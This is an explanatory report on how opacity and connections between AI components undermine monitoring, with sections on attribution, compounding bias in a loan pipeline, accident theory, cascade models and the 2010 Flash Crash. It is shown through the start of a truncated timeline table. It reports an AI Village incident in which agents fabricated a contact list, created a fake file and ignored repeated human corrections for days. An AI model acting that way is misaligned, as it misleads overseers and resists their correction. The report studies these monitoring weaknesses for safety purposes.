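# How opacity and connections between AI systems weaken monitoring

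## What monitoring needs, and how opacity and connections get in its way

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and interpreting information about it while it operates, so that someone can act on that information in time. Developers also test systems before release, but those tests run under controlled conditions and cannot reproduce every way that users, new data and other software will later affect a system.

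Most AI products no longer come from a single maker. A firm typically assembles them from components, which are separately built or supplied parts such as models, tools and agents. An agent is an AI system that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result, with limited human involvement. Two properties of these assemblies matter for monitoring. Opacity is the degree to which the people responsible for a system cannot see or understand what it does and why. Connectivity is the number and strength of the links through which one system's behaviour changes another's. If these properties can weaken monitoring while the rules and limits for each system stay the same, an operator can lose track of what a system is doing without anyone breaking a rule.

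### The four steps of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, count any kind of measurement after deployment as monitoring, so a log that nobody reads would qualify. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, instead describe oversight, which requires that the humans responsible can interpret what agents do and intervene. They treat attribution, which means finding out which component caused an outcome and whose it was, as a separate practice. Together, these definitions give four steps: recording what the system does, interpreting the record, attributing the outcome to a cause, and intervening in time.

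Monitoring fails if any one step is missing. Without a record, there is nothing to interpret, and if nobody can interpret the record, nobody will raise an alarm. Without attribution, the operator doesn't know what to repair after an alarm. A correct diagnosis made after the money has left the account can explain the loss but not prevent it. Attribution is a partial exception, because an operator can sometimes skip it by switching everything off, but the fault will still be there at the restart.

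Practitioners report trouble at every step of monitoring. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants described logs scattered across distributed infrastructure. They lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs against, and some did not know what the plan was after a monitor flagged an anomaly. These are opinions, so they help identify the difficulties but don't measure how common each one is.

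Attribution can fail in three ways, according to Reid and colleagues. The log may be incomplete. It may be complete, but with the decisive step hard to find among thousands of others. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping helps with the first two problems but not the third.

Timely intervention depends on detection delay, the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act on it knows of it. The tolerable delay depends on how quickly faults spread through the links between systems. Under tight coupling, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, links are so fast or rigid that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Detecting a fault after ten minutes is soon enough to contain it if it takes a day to spread, but not if it takes a second. Intervention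 is also harder across firms, because once an agent has committed its owner to a transaction with another organisation, the owner cannot reverse it alone.

### Three sources of opacity

*Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning. A slightly different division is more useful for connected systems, because each source calls for a different remedy. The sources in this division are a model whose workings nobody understands, a supplier who does not disclose information, and interactions that no single party records.

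*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that large neural networks can be opaque even to someone with access to every weight (the numbers set by training), because the weights may not reveal why the model produced a particular output. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) objects that people exaggerate how far this prevents useful disclosure. It argues that data scientists have rigorous ways to interpret such models, that disclosing objectives and training data permits real scrutiny, and that claiming a model is inscrutable can help a firm avoid accountability. The two papers partly address different questions. A lender can measure which applicants its model rejects without knowing how the model works, so this kind of opacity need not prevent recording or much of interpretation. It is a bigger obstacle to attribution, which requires someone to explain why the model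 produced an output.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls supplier secrecy the simplest form of opacity, with a straightforward response in governance. But a long supply chain has many suppliers to ask. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions a firm gives a language model ahead of the user's text. Each firm in the chain can add its own prompt but can't see the others, even though together they shape the model's answer. Suppliers may also have nothing to disclose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they can create risks without knowing it, and that some risks arise only when their technologies interact.

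Interactions of that kind are the third source. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models a supply chain as a graph, with components as points and dependencies as arrows. A firm usually knows which components feed directly into its own, and sometimes which components feed into those, but little about anything further back. Suppose it buys a base model and then a specialist dataset to train it further, unaware that the dataset overlaps with the base model's original training data. The finished product may be overconfident on the shared material, and the firm has no reason to watch for this. Both suppliers could truthfully answer every question about their own products without revealing the problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when agents start further agents, the chain grows faster than any one party's ability to trace it.

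Hopkins and colleagues also show how secrecy and chain length can together make explanations less accurate. They consider a firm that must explain its automated decisions but cannot inspect the models upstream. It receives an approximate explanation from each supplier and combines them using the chain rule of calculus. If the explanation at the top of the chain has an expected squared error of *e*, and the chain has *d* stages, the error at the bottom is at most C^(d−1) × *e*, plus a term that accumulates stage by stage. The constant C depends on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the explanations are. If C exceeds one, the bound grows exponentially with the chain's length. In simulations with small neural networks and synthetic data, as chains grew longer and wider, the combined explanations differed more from those of an observer with access to the whole chain.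 People who followed the combined explanations would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. The researchers concede that their training conditions were not realistic, so the trend matters more than its size.

### The links between deployed systems

Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, and the same definition serves for AI systems generally. Four kinds matter most:

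- Shared foundation models. Many firms adapt or rent the same large general-purpose model, sometimes through an intermediary.
- Tool calls. A model's output triggers other software, such as a search or a payment, and the result flows back into the model.
- Shared data. Systems train on the same datasets, or read and write the same files.
- Messages between agents. One agent hands another a task or an answer, often in free text that leaves room for misreading.

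*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies 37,472 relationships among 4,520 organisations, using public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. One recorded path runs from OpenAI through a Microsoft Azure licence to ByteDance. In other recorded relationships, Scale AI prepares or labels training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The total includes investments and lawsuits as well as technical links, and it can count a relationship again in each month that documents mention it. It leaves out private deals.

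### Cascades and common-cause failures

Several components can fail at about the same time for two different reasons. In a cascade, one component's failure causes others to fail, and those failures cause more. In a common-cause failure, the components fail together because they share a dependency, and none of them caused another to fail.

In mid-2025, an error spread between agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while four agents were organising an event. Asked to look the list up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. People had noticed the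 error, but their attempts to correct the agents failed until a human stepped in and ended the search.

A shared model is the usually suspected source of common-cause failure. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and co-authors, who found in work on more than 350 language models that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance when a question has few wrong options. Still, a firm that uses one model to check another has less protection than two independent opinions would give, and an investigator has no messages between the models to trace.

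The remedies differ too. Using models from different makers reduces the risk of shared errors, but the AI Village group already had that mix, and the invented list still spread.

### A loan decision in five parts

Monitoring can fail even when every component is within its limits. Suppose a loan application passes through five components from different suppliers: a document reader, a fraud score, a credit model, a pricing model and a customer agent that takes the applicant through to signature. Each has a formal boundary, meaning what a law, licence or internal policy requires someone to monitor and the limits it sets. Here the limit is a 5% bias, which means that creditworthy applicants from group A may pass a stage at up to 1.05 times the rate of those from group B. If every component is exactly at its limit and 90% of creditworthy applicants from group A pass each stage, then 85.7% of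 those from group B do.

| After this component | Group A remaining, of 100 | Group B remaining, of 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.05 |
| Fraud score | 81.0 | 73.5 | 1.10 |
| Credit model | 72.9 | 63.0 | 1.16 |
| Pricing model | 65.6 | 54.0 | 1.22 |
| Customer agent | 59.0 | 46.3 | 1.28 |

The final ratio is 1.05 to the fifth power, or about 1.28. Out of every hundred creditworthy applicants in each group, 59 from group A and 46 from group B get a loan. Each of the five suppliers can still truthfully report that its component is within bounds.

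The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the effects multiply. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved a multiplication rule for two stages in *Fair Pipelines*, and the same algebra extends to five. The rule holds only if nobody reaches the end without passing every stage, and if each stage's bias is measured among the people who deserve the final outcome. The second condition is hard to meet. A supplier of document readers will probably test on legible documents without knowing which applicants are creditworthy, so its bias in this chain may differ from the certified 5%.

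The other assumption is that all five components favour the same group. Suppose instead that each independently had an equal chance of favouring either group by the full 5%. All five would then agree in only 2 cases out of 32, and in 20 cases the final bias would be no larger than that of a single component. Bower and colleagues give a hiring example in which a threefold preference at the interview stage and an equal penalty at the hiring stage cancel out. Shared foundation models or training data make components more likely to favour the same group, and this could happen in the loan example.

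Real systems need not follow this multiplication. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that components that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that apparently unfair components can form a fair one. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) found that when people drop out along the way, unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, so 28% is not an upper limit.

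Experimental results are mixed in the same way. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 groups of three language models that debated credit and income decisions, and measured bias as the gap in accuracy between men and women. In one group, the models had gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 alone and about 0.135 together, while another group had a smaller gap than any of its members. The median change across groups was a reduction of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data, but in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by more than 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data. Proportional changes look large when the starting gap is tiny, and these models debated each other rather than acting as stages in a pipeline. Still, the results are evidence against any general claim that small biases add up, and they support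 Reid and colleagues' advice to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

For the loan, an end-to-end check would compare creditworthy applicants at the start with signed loans at the end. It would reveal the gap between 59 and 46 whatever the components' own reports contained. Whoever runs the check needs to join records from all five stages and know which applicants were creditworthy. Creditworthiness is hard to establish because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The check also would not settle which component was responsible, since all five contributed equally and each stayed within its limit.

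### The claims that need evidence

The loan example is arithmetic, so it cannot show that such failures happen. The argument about opacity and connectivity consists of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Opacity is growing. An account of how opaque systems are today does not settle this. It takes the same measure of disclosure or understanding at two dates.
- Connectivity is growing. More reported deals may partly reflect more reporting. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives, found deliberate coordination between agents still rare in mid-2026.
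- The two together weaken monitoring. The best evidence would hold rules and limits fixed, vary visibility and links, and compare detection delay, missed faults and wrong attributions. Links can also help: a fixed format for messages between agents gives the operator a natural place to attach a log.
- Failures spread as a result. This takes a traced path from one component to the next, to rule out a common cause, and some reason to think that better monitoring would have stopped the failure. In the AI Village people saw the mistake early, and it continued for days.

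## Theory of accidents, cascades and observation

Theory can show how opacity and connectivity might weaken monitoring, and under what conditions, but not how often they do. The oldest account comes from the study of industrial accidents. Physicists, economists and network scientists later built mathematical models of how failures spread through a network and how much of a network someone has to measure to know its state. Extra connections are dangerous in some of these models and protective in others, mostly because researchers made different assumptions about what passes along a connection.

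### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from the structure of a system rather than from an unusually bad part, operator or manager. He observed that small faults are always present because no parts or staff are perfect. In most systems these faults stay separate, and people fix them one at a time. In systems with what Perrow called interactive complexity, faults can combine in sequences that nobody planned and that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. If such a system is also tightly coupled, the combined fault spreads before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are common.

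His definition of interactive complexity already includes some opacity, so his theory cannot easily separate the effect of opacity from the effect of connections.

Perrow's starting point was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and when backup pumps started, closed valves blocked their water. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system until a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control room had plenty of alarms and instruments, but the light for this valve tracked the command sent to it rather than its position. The light went out when the valve received its signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. An AI agent's log can have the same flaw if it records that the agent called a tool but not what the tool then did.

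Perrow thought that nobody could manage such a system well, because its two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Unexpected interactions call for decentralised authority, since the people nearest the fault need freedom to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling calls for centralised authority, since staff must carry out a prescribed response without time to deliberate. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can leave decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both arrangements at once. Perrow advised simplifying or loosening such systems where possible and abandoning the most dangerous ones, including nuclear power. Operators of connected AI agents face a similar choice. An automatic rule that shuts down any agent that behaves oddly is fast but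 may shut down the wrong one, while a person who investigates first may finish too late.

Adding safety devices does not reliably prevent accidents, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. *Learning from Normal Accidents* (Sagan, 2004) describes two further side effects. Staff may take less care because they expect the backup to catch their mistakes, and managers may run the system harder because it seems safer. The same problems could arise when a firm adds a second AI model to check the outputs of the first.

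### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, all of which ran complex and hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies as what the group called a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

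The group's findings challenge Perrow's claim that no organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once. On a carrier, the crew follow the chain of command during routine work, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Staff train constantly, report small errors promptly and treat each one as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system.

It is unclear how far this reply applies to AI. People on a flight deck can watch one another work, and they repeat the same operations often enough to learn what normal looks like. A firm that buys components from five suppliers has neither advantage. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson et al., 2009) also argues that some of the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that one pilot's mistake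 leaves time to warn the others. On that reading, air traffic control is safe partly because its designers followed Perrow's advice and loosened the coupling.

A deeper objection is that Perrow's theory is hard to test. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst can classify a system after learning whether it had an accident. His *Was Three Mile Island a Normal Accident?* (2001) argued that ordinary management failures explain even Perrow's central case. In 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had misread the situation in a similar way, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

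Perrow also set no deadline for the accidents he predicted, so a clean record cannot refute him. High-reliability theory is hard to refute too, because an organisation that has a disaster stops counting as highly reliable. Sagan tried to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using close calls involving US nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He found more dangerous incidents than high-reliability theory predicts, and judged that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. But none of the incidents led to an accidental nuclear war, which high-reliability theorists could cite in their favour.

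A weaker, more testable version of Perrow's claim is that, even with equally careful operators, hidden interactions and tight coupling delay detection and make failures larger. Researchers can check this by measuring detection delay, without deciding whether any accident is inevitable.

### How practice drifts while the rules stay the same

Perrow explained how faults combine, but not why a system that was once safe becomes less so. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen addressed this in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as movement within three limits, beyond which the organisation loses too much money, the staff have too much work, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push activity away from financial failure and staff push it away from overwork, and both pressures move it towards the safety limit. People constantly try small variations in how they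 work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and they keep those that save money or effort.

Drift is hard to notice in a system with several layers of protection, because someone who weakens one layer usually sees no effect while the others still hold. Whether that shortcut is safe depends on what other people, who may work elsewhere, have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable had each made choices that could look reasonable to them. Rasmussen recommended making the safety limit visible to the people working near it. He doubted that a wider margin alone would help for long, because the same pressures would use it up.

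Rasmussen's accident theory applies more directly than the others to monitoring that weakens while the rules stay fixed. Suppose a bank's fraud team receives too many false alarms and raises the score at which its software alerts a person. The new setting is within policy. A payments firm that relies on the bank's alerts has cut its own manual checks on the same grounds. Each change is safe without the other, but neither firm sees the other's settings. Rasmussen gave no rate for this drift, and his account does not predict how long a particular system has before an accident. Showing drift in an AI deployment would require comparing actual practice at two dates, since the written policy might be identical at both.

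Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications are often part of opaque, tightly coupled networks, and that competition pushes their owners to put performance ahead of caution. Failures could then cascade quickly and be hard to contain, or even to detect in time. Maas thought large cascading errors were inevitable, but he still used Perrow's analysis to develop recommendations for policymakers and for safer deployment.

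Maas argued by analogy, before anyone had deployed today's language-model agents, so his paper is not evidence about how often they fail. Software also differs from a reactor in ways that can make failures easier or harder to handle. An operator can pause an AI system, restore an earlier version and replay the inputs that came before a failure, but can do none of this with a melting fuel rod. Replay can make attribution much easier if the logs include every message and tool result from outside. But a supplier can change a model for all its customers at once, so one bad update may reach thousands of systems simultaneously.

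### Pairs, chains and delays

The number of possible pairs of components in a system grows faster than the number of components, and can quickly exceed what people can monitor. A system of *n* components has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five components form 10 pairs, ten components form 45, and 100 components form 4,950. If testing one pair took ten minutes, testing every pair among 100 components would take 825 hours.

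The formula counts possible links, and most systems have far fewer. The five components of the loan application, for example, form a chain with only four direct links. But some harms appear only when three components interact, and 100 components can form 161,700 groups of three. The formula can help estimate how much testing a system might need, but it doesn't give the probability of failure.

Errors can also accumulate along a chain. If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For 95% of tasks to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

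The 60% figure holds only if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If the same difficult cases cause errors at all ten steps, 5% of tasks fail and the other 95% succeed. If no task meets more than one error, the failure rates add up and half of all tasks fail. An operator who doesn't know how errors overlap can therefore say only that between 50% and 95% of tasks will succeed. When errors are independent, a check after each step that repairs four out of five makes each step 99% reliable and raises the chain's success rate from 60% to about 90%.

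Different language models tend to give the same wrong answers. This could make a pipeline succeed more often than multiplying the success rates of its steps would suggest, because the errors fall in fewer runs. It could also make the pipeline's monitors less effective than they appear. Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors will both miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but if they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing.

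The last calculation gives the number of components already affected when somebody finds out. If that number starts at one and doubles in every period T, it reaches 2^(D/T) after a detection delay of D.

| Detection delay | Doubling every 2 minutes | Doubling every minute | Doubling every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 6 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 minutes | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

If the number of affected components starts at one and doubles every minute, 32 are affected after a five-minute delay and about 1,000 after ten minutes. Opacity can lengthen the delay, and connectivity can shorten the doubling time. Doubling the five-minute delay or halving the doubling time raises the number from 32 to 1,024, but doing both raises it to over a million. The combined effect is much greater than the sum of the separate effects, which is the strongest reason in this arithmetic for studying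 opacity and connectivity together.

A fault stops spreading when it runs out of components. If failures double every minute in a system of 1,000 components, nearly all have failed by the tenth minute, and a longer delay adds few failures. The spread also depends on how the components are connected. If a fault moves along a single chain at one component per minute, only 11 are affected after ten minutes. Constant doubling is an assumption, and experiments with connected agents are needed to test whether their errors spread that way.

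### When a small failure spreads through a network

The doubling calculation ignores differences between components. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each node in a network a threshold. For example, a node might start out working and fail permanently once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches its threshold. Watts wanted to explain why systems that have survived many shocks sometimes collapse after one that looks no different.

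With a threshold of 18%, one failed neighbour brings down a node with five neighbours (20% failed) but not a node with six (about 17%). Watts called a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour can bring it down. He showed that a small initial failure can spread across a very large random network only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that reaches a substantial share of the network. Failures can't spread far if nodes have too few connections, and if they have too many, most nodes have enough healthy neighbours to survive. Large cascades therefore happen only when the average number of neighbours per node is between about one and, for an 18% threshold, about six.

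Near the upper end of that range, large cascades are rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 simulations, Watts started a failure at a single random node in a network of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours. Only one simulation produced a large cascade, which took over almost the whole network. If one in 1,000 were the true rate, an operator would have a 61% chance of seeing no large cascade in 500 shocks, so a good safety record would be weak evidence that the danger was low.

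Cascades happened under a wider range of conditions when thresholds differed from node to node. But large differences in the number of neighbours made random shocks less dangerous, though a shock to a highly connected node could still be much more likely than average to start a cascade.

Watts started his cascades from a single node, but a shared dependency can bring down several nodes at once. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* notes that, in this kind of model, the size of a cascade depends on how many nodes fail at the start. A node with ten neighbours and an 18% threshold survives if one neighbour fails but fails if two do. A common-cause failure can therefore set off a cascade that no single fault would have started.

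Whether the threshold rule fits AI depends on how a component uses its inputs. It fits an agent that polls ten others and follows the majority, because adding sources dilutes each error. But it does not fit a payment tool that acts on every instruction it receives, because a single wrong instruction is enough to cause a wrong payment, and each additional sender is another possible source of error.

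Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid whose stations rely on computers for control and a computer network that relies on those stations for electricity. Each node has one partner in the other network, and works only if that partner works and the node is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Removing nodes from one network disables their partners in the other. The second network then breaks up, the nodes cut off from its main cluster fail, and their partners in the first network fail too. This repeats until the failures stop or neither network works.

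Two random networks that depend on each other collapse after far fewer failures than a single one. If each node has four neighbours on average, a single network loses its main cluster when about 75% of its nodes are gone. For a dependent pair, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the share of nodes surviving the initial failure must be at least 2.4554 divided by the average number of neighbours. With four neighbours, that is 61%, so an initial loss of about 39% is enough to bring down both networks.

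The pair also collapses suddenly. Just before the critical point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and just beyond it almost none do. A single network that had lost the same 39% of its nodes would still have about 54% of its original nodes in its main cluster. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes isolated networks declining gradually and interdependent ones collapsing abruptly. An operator who waits for a visible decline before acting could therefore act too late.

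However, a system only slightly past the critical point fails over many rounds. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from that point, so a system four times closer takes about twice as many rounds to collapse. Whether that leaves time to intervene depends on how long each round takes.

The 39% figure should not be applied to AI supply chains, because the sudden collapse comes from failures passing back and forth, and much AI dependence runs one way. A chatbot stops working if its foundation model is unavailable, but the foundation model still works if the chatbot fails. The one-to-one pairing also differs from a market in which thousands of products use a handful of models. Agents that continually exchange tasks and results are closer to the mutual dependence in the theoretical model, though their links may not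 be random and an agent may not fail completely when its partner does.

### When connections absorb a shock

Other models show that some connection can make a system safer. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a sandpile model. They dropped grains, which represent load such as electric current, onto random nodes. A node with more grains than it can hold passes one to each neighbour, and the neighbours may then overflow too. A few grains disappear along the way, which stops the load from growing forever.

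They joined two such networks and varied the number of links between them. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from one in 2,000 to about one in 13, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed excess load. With still more links, large cascades became more likely again, partly because the neighbour could send its own excess load back. Each link also increased the total load the networks could hold, so a bad cascade could spill more.

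Owners who added links to protect their own network could increase the largest cascades across the whole system. The best number of links for avoiding large cascades also produced more small ones than having no links. When two networks differed in capacity or load, the best number of links was different for each, so at most one could have its best number. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them, and their mathematical approximations agreed well with those simulations. This agreement supports the mathematics, but the model still represents electric power crudely, as sand.

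The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi reached a related result about banks in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). They found that dense connections make a financial system more stable when shocks are small but more fragile when shocks are large enough. As a simplified example, suppose that ten lenders can each absorb a loss of 2, and that a borrower defaults on 10. If the ten share the loss equally, each loses 1 and all survive, but a lender that carried the whole loss would fail. If the borrower instead defaults on 30 and the ten share the loss equally, each loses 3 and all fail. But if the borrower had dealt with only two of the lenders, and those two owed nothing to the rest, the other eight would be safe.

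Before the 2007 crisis, finance researchers mostly thought that spreading debts among many banks made the system more stable, according to *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives*. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2017) later showed that market integration and diversification can create loops of obligations that amplify distress. *DebtRank*, a paper on measuring how shocks spread between financial institutions, adds that no single network structure is the most robust in every situation. Any claim about whether connections make a system more stable therefore has to specify the kind and size of shock.

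For AI, it matters whether the thing that spreads gets smaller when components share it. If an agent with too many requests passes half to another, each has less to do than the first agent had, and the sandpile result may apply. A false statement doesn't shrink this way, because an agent that sends it to ten others still has it, so eleven agents now do. The invented contact list in the AI Village spread like this. Connections can still help against false statements if the recipients check them and report back.

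### What an observer can work out from partial information

The cascade models describe a network that the modeller can see in full, but a regulator or operator usually has an incomplete and slightly wrong picture of it. *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) models banks that have contracts with each other and hold some of the same assets, so each bank's chance of default depends on the chances of all the others. In this model, small errors in knowledge of the contracts can lead to large errors in the estimated probability of a systemic default, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the network of contracts becomes more complex.

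In slides about the paper, co-author Joseph Stiglitz points out that when banks depend on each other, the equations can have several solutions or none. For example, when each of two banks can pay only if the other does, the contracts are consistent with both paying and with both defaulting.

A simpler calculation than the one in the paper shows how a feedback loop can magnify a small error. Suppose one unit of distress enters a loop, and a fraction *w* of it returns after each trip around. The total is 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w). If a regulator believes that w is 0.10 and the true value is 5% higher, at 0.105, the true total is only 0.6% above the estimate. If the regulator believes that w is 0.90 and the true value is again 5% higher, at 0.945, the true total is 18.2 instead of 10, or 82% above the estimate. The same percentage error in w therefore produces a much larger error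 in the total when the links are strong.

This result is the closest these models come to the central claim about opacity and connectivity, because the observer's estimate gets worse as the links strengthen, even when the quality of information stays the same. It applies only if the links form loops, since a short chain with no way back does not amplify errors without limit. It also requires knowing how much of a problem each link passes on. A loan contract gives an amount, but a contract to use an AI model does not state what fraction of the model's mistakes will reach the customer.

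Network scientists have also asked how few nodes someone needs to measure. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, called a system observable if measurements of some of its parts are enough to reconstruct the state of every other part. In a network of chemical reactions, they drew an arrow from chemical X to chemical Y if the rate at which X changes depends on Y, because watching X over time then gives information about Y. They then found the groups in which every chemical can be reached from every other by following the arrows. If no arrow enters a group from outside, measurements outside it can't reveal its state, so the observer needs at least one sensor inside it.

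They applied this method to the chemistry of whole organisms:

| Organism | Chemicals in the network | Minimum to measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium | 1,668 | 96 | 5.8% |
| Baker's yeast | 1,060 | 99 | 9.3% |
| Human | 2,763 | 293 | 10.6% |

The shares are low because 83% to 91% of the chemicals belong to one huge group that arrows enter from outside, so sensors outside the group can reveal its state. Liu and colleagues also generated 1,000 random chemical systems and found that the minimum set of sensors was sufficient in every one without isolated reactions.

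In this method, adding a known link can lower the minimum number of sensors but never raise it. This is evidence that connections do not always make monitoring harder. A link that carries trouble from one component to another also carries information about where the trouble came from, which an observer with a correct map can use.

Liu and colleagues chose their sensors without knowing reaction rates, but they needed an accurate list of which chemicals affect which, which is hard to get. They expected noisy measurements to increase the number of sensors needed. The right sensors guarantee only that the measurements contain the necessary information, and someone still has to build a procedure to extract it. In *Through a sensor, clearly* (2013), Liu explains that nobody can build one that fully reconstructs the system's state without knowing the system's parameters. Links that come and go are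 a further problem. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* gives an example with three variables, any of which can serve as the sensor while every link is active. If one link disappears, one of the three no longer works.

Firms that combine AI components often lack that kind of map. Agents can also change the links during a task by choosing new tools or contacting new agents. The 5–10% range comes from chemistry and is not evidence that logging 100 agents out of 1,000 would be enough. But the method does suggest that an operator with a limited budget should find out which components affect which before deciding where to put the logs.

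### Which assumptions carry over to AI systems

Some assumptions behind these theories match what firms and researchers already describe. AI products share components, so common-cause failures are possible. Software can pass on a result faster than a person can read it, so the systems are tightly coupled wherever no one has added a pause or an approval step. Outsiders see only part of the network.

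The assumption that each component either works or has failed is much less certain for AI systems. A language model can answer 98 questions correctly and two wrongly, and nobody may be able to tell which two. A tripped power line is plainly out of service, but an AI component that gives plausible wrong answers stays in service and keeps sending them to other components, so its failure may be harder to detect than the cascade models imply.

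How well AI agents resist failures and recover from them is also an open question. In the models of Watts and of Buldyrev and colleagues, a failed node never recovers during the cascade. AI agents may reject a strange message, ask for confirmation or repair each other's work, all of which would slow a cascade. They may also repeat an error with more confidence than its source had, which would speed it up. How often each happens depends on the AI models, their instructions and the task, so researchers have to measure it.

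A larger gap is that these cascade models include no monitor who could notice a failure, interpret it or disconnect a node while the cascade is under way. The two models of observation describe what someone could estimate or reconstruct, but not whether that person could act before the damage spread. The delay calculation connects observation to the spread of damage, but only by assuming a doubling time and a detection delay.

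## Investigations of automated trading failures

Automated trading offers a partial test of these theories, because exchanges keep time-stamped records and regulators can compel firms to hand over theirs. Investigations of two US failures, the Flash Crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital losses of 2012, show what the people monitoring connected programs could see during the failures. The programs at the centre of both cases followed rules that people had written, and neither case involved a language model. Any opacity therefore came from undisclosed information and unrecorded interactions rather than from a model that no one could interpret.

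### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the fall, and their staff set out the official explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

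Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. A mutual fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. For every 1,000 contracts they traded among themselves in one minute, the fund's program could sell another 90 in the next.

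| Time in New York | What happened to E-Mini futures |
|---|---|
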